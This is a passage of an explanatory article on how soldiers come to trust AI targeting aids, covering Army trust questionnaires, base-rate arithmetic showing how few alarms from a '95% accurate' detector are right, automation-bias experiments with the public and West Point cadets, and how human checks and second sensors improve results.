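The same laboratory has tried to measure trust while soldiers use the machines. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe work with 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame with 13 people to force-on-force exercises and live fire. The main systems were armed drones and a four-legged robot carrying a gun.

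The live-fire event had the most promising design. Eighteen soldiers, in three groups, used a drone to drop training rounds on fixed targets, and the drone performed better for some groups than for others. If trust is well calibrated, it should be lower in the groups for which the drone performed worse. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six operators could align the gun's sights and finish a round of practice. The team has not published the groups' ratings. It also recorded how much soldiers relied on the weapons in a virtual battle, but was still analysing the data when the paper appeared.

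The published result concerns the questionnaire itself. The team ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike and assumes that the questions in each group have something in common. Mezzacappa's slides list two factors: whether the device follows the mission plan and works, and whether it is negligent or dangerous. These suggest that a soldier may think a robot is competent but still consider it dangerous, a difference that a single trust score would hide.

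In the full paper, Mezzacappa and colleagues report four factors. The third is how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth, which they call an "odd outcome", consists of positive questions about trust that ran opposite to what the model should produce. They conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The first two factors are a reasonable starting point for a better questionnaire, but they don't establish that soldiers' trust has two parts.

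### What a 95% accurate detector gets wrong

Another problem with the soldiers' demand for 90% accuracy is that a detector can meet it and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. In the earlier armed drone example, one vehicle in ten near the town was military, but hostile vehicles may be much rarer.

If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it raises an alarm for 19 of the hostile vehicles and for 49 (5%) of the 980 harmless ones. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or about 28%, are right. A soldier who hears "95% accurate" and assumes that 95% of alarms are right will rely on them far too much, even without misreading anything on the screen. Overall accuracy is a poor standard here, since a broken detector that never raised an alarm would classify 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly.

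A change of terrain makes this worse. Suppose the unit moves from open desert to farmland, where barns and combine harvesters make the detector less accurate. It now finds only 16 of the 20 hostile vehicles and flags 10% of the harmless ones, or 98. Of the 114 alarms, 14% are correct. The detector would still meet a 90% standard for harmless vehicles, and the soldiers may not know that its performance has changed.

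An enemy can do similar damage on purpose. If it puts 40 inflatable tanks in the original desert and the detector flags 38 of them, there are 106 alarms and only 18% are right. After a day of chasing decoys, soldiers could easily go from relying on the detector too much to ignoring it, which would help the enemy's real tanks.

### Experiments on overreliance

People have died both when crews trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which Patriot missile batteries' automated tracking and identification failed and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The opposite happened in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026),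 the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have helped in the Patriot accidents, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. This is better than asking people how much they trust AI, because a researcher can see who abandons a correct answer after bad advice and who keeps a wrong one despite good advice.

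Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the adviser was described as highly competent or less so.

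This suggests that a short Army introduction to AI could do harm by making soldiers confident enough to stop checking the AI without teaching them enough to know when they should check it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through a course.

It also did not test soldiers as a group. Horowitz and Kahn defended this by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to do such a task differently from the public. But in the later study, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in their trust. Earlier research had given reason to fear the opposite, since officers work under pressure to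 decide quickly and may defer to machines they expect to be accurate.

This is the most direct evidence here on how future officers treat a machine's advice, and it is encouraging. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training helps, though they say they can't prove it. There are at least two other explanations. West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful before they arrived. The public also took the test at least two years before the cadets, who had that time to watch chatbots make mistakes. And the cadets were not under fire. They were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, and they may not be as careful once they are tired lieutenants.

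Overreliance may be harder to prevent as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use an aid that rarely errs get little practice in catching its errors.

According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. That result doesn't show how often the 20 would accept a bad recommendation. Measuring this would require an exercise that put known errors into the software's output and counted how many people accepted.

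### What training and a human check can repair

Training can correct soldiers' estimates of how often an alarm is right. A soldier who knows that only 28% of alarms are right will treat each one as a reason to look. Training can also teach people which changes in conditions, such as farmland or signs of decoys, should make them trust the machine less. Government Executive (2020) reported an early experiment that tried to go further. A researcher named Yurkovich had people train their own robots in simulation before working with them, but the results were inconclusive.

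Bailey said on The Convergence that checking an AI takes knowledge of the subject as well as of AI. One of the show's hosts had complained that chatbots confidently make mistakes and cite sources that don't exist, and Bailey replied that someone who knows no mathematics can't tell whether a mathematical paper written by AI is true. By the same reasoning, the soldier checking the detector has to know what an enemy vehicle looks like under a net.

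Suppose the soldier checks all 68 alarms from the desert, recognises nine in ten of the harmless vehicles, and wrongly dismisses two of the 19 hostile ones. About 22 alarms remain, and 17 of them, or roughly three-quarters, are right, compared with 28% if the soldier approves every alarm. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that the military should pay less attention to the reliability of the model and more to how well people and machines think together, and this improvement with the same detector shows what he could mean. At 15 seconds an alarm, the check takes 17 minutes in the desert and more than 28 on the farmland.

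The improvement also depends on the person and the machine making different mistakes. A decoy that fools the software may well fool someone looking at the same picture. If the soldier catches only eight of the 38 flagged decoys, 52 alarms remain and a third of them are right. More training might help a little, but a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, would probably help more, since an inflatable tank has no warm engine. A person who checks only alarms will also never see the hostile vehicle that the detector missed in the desert, or the four it missed on the farmland.
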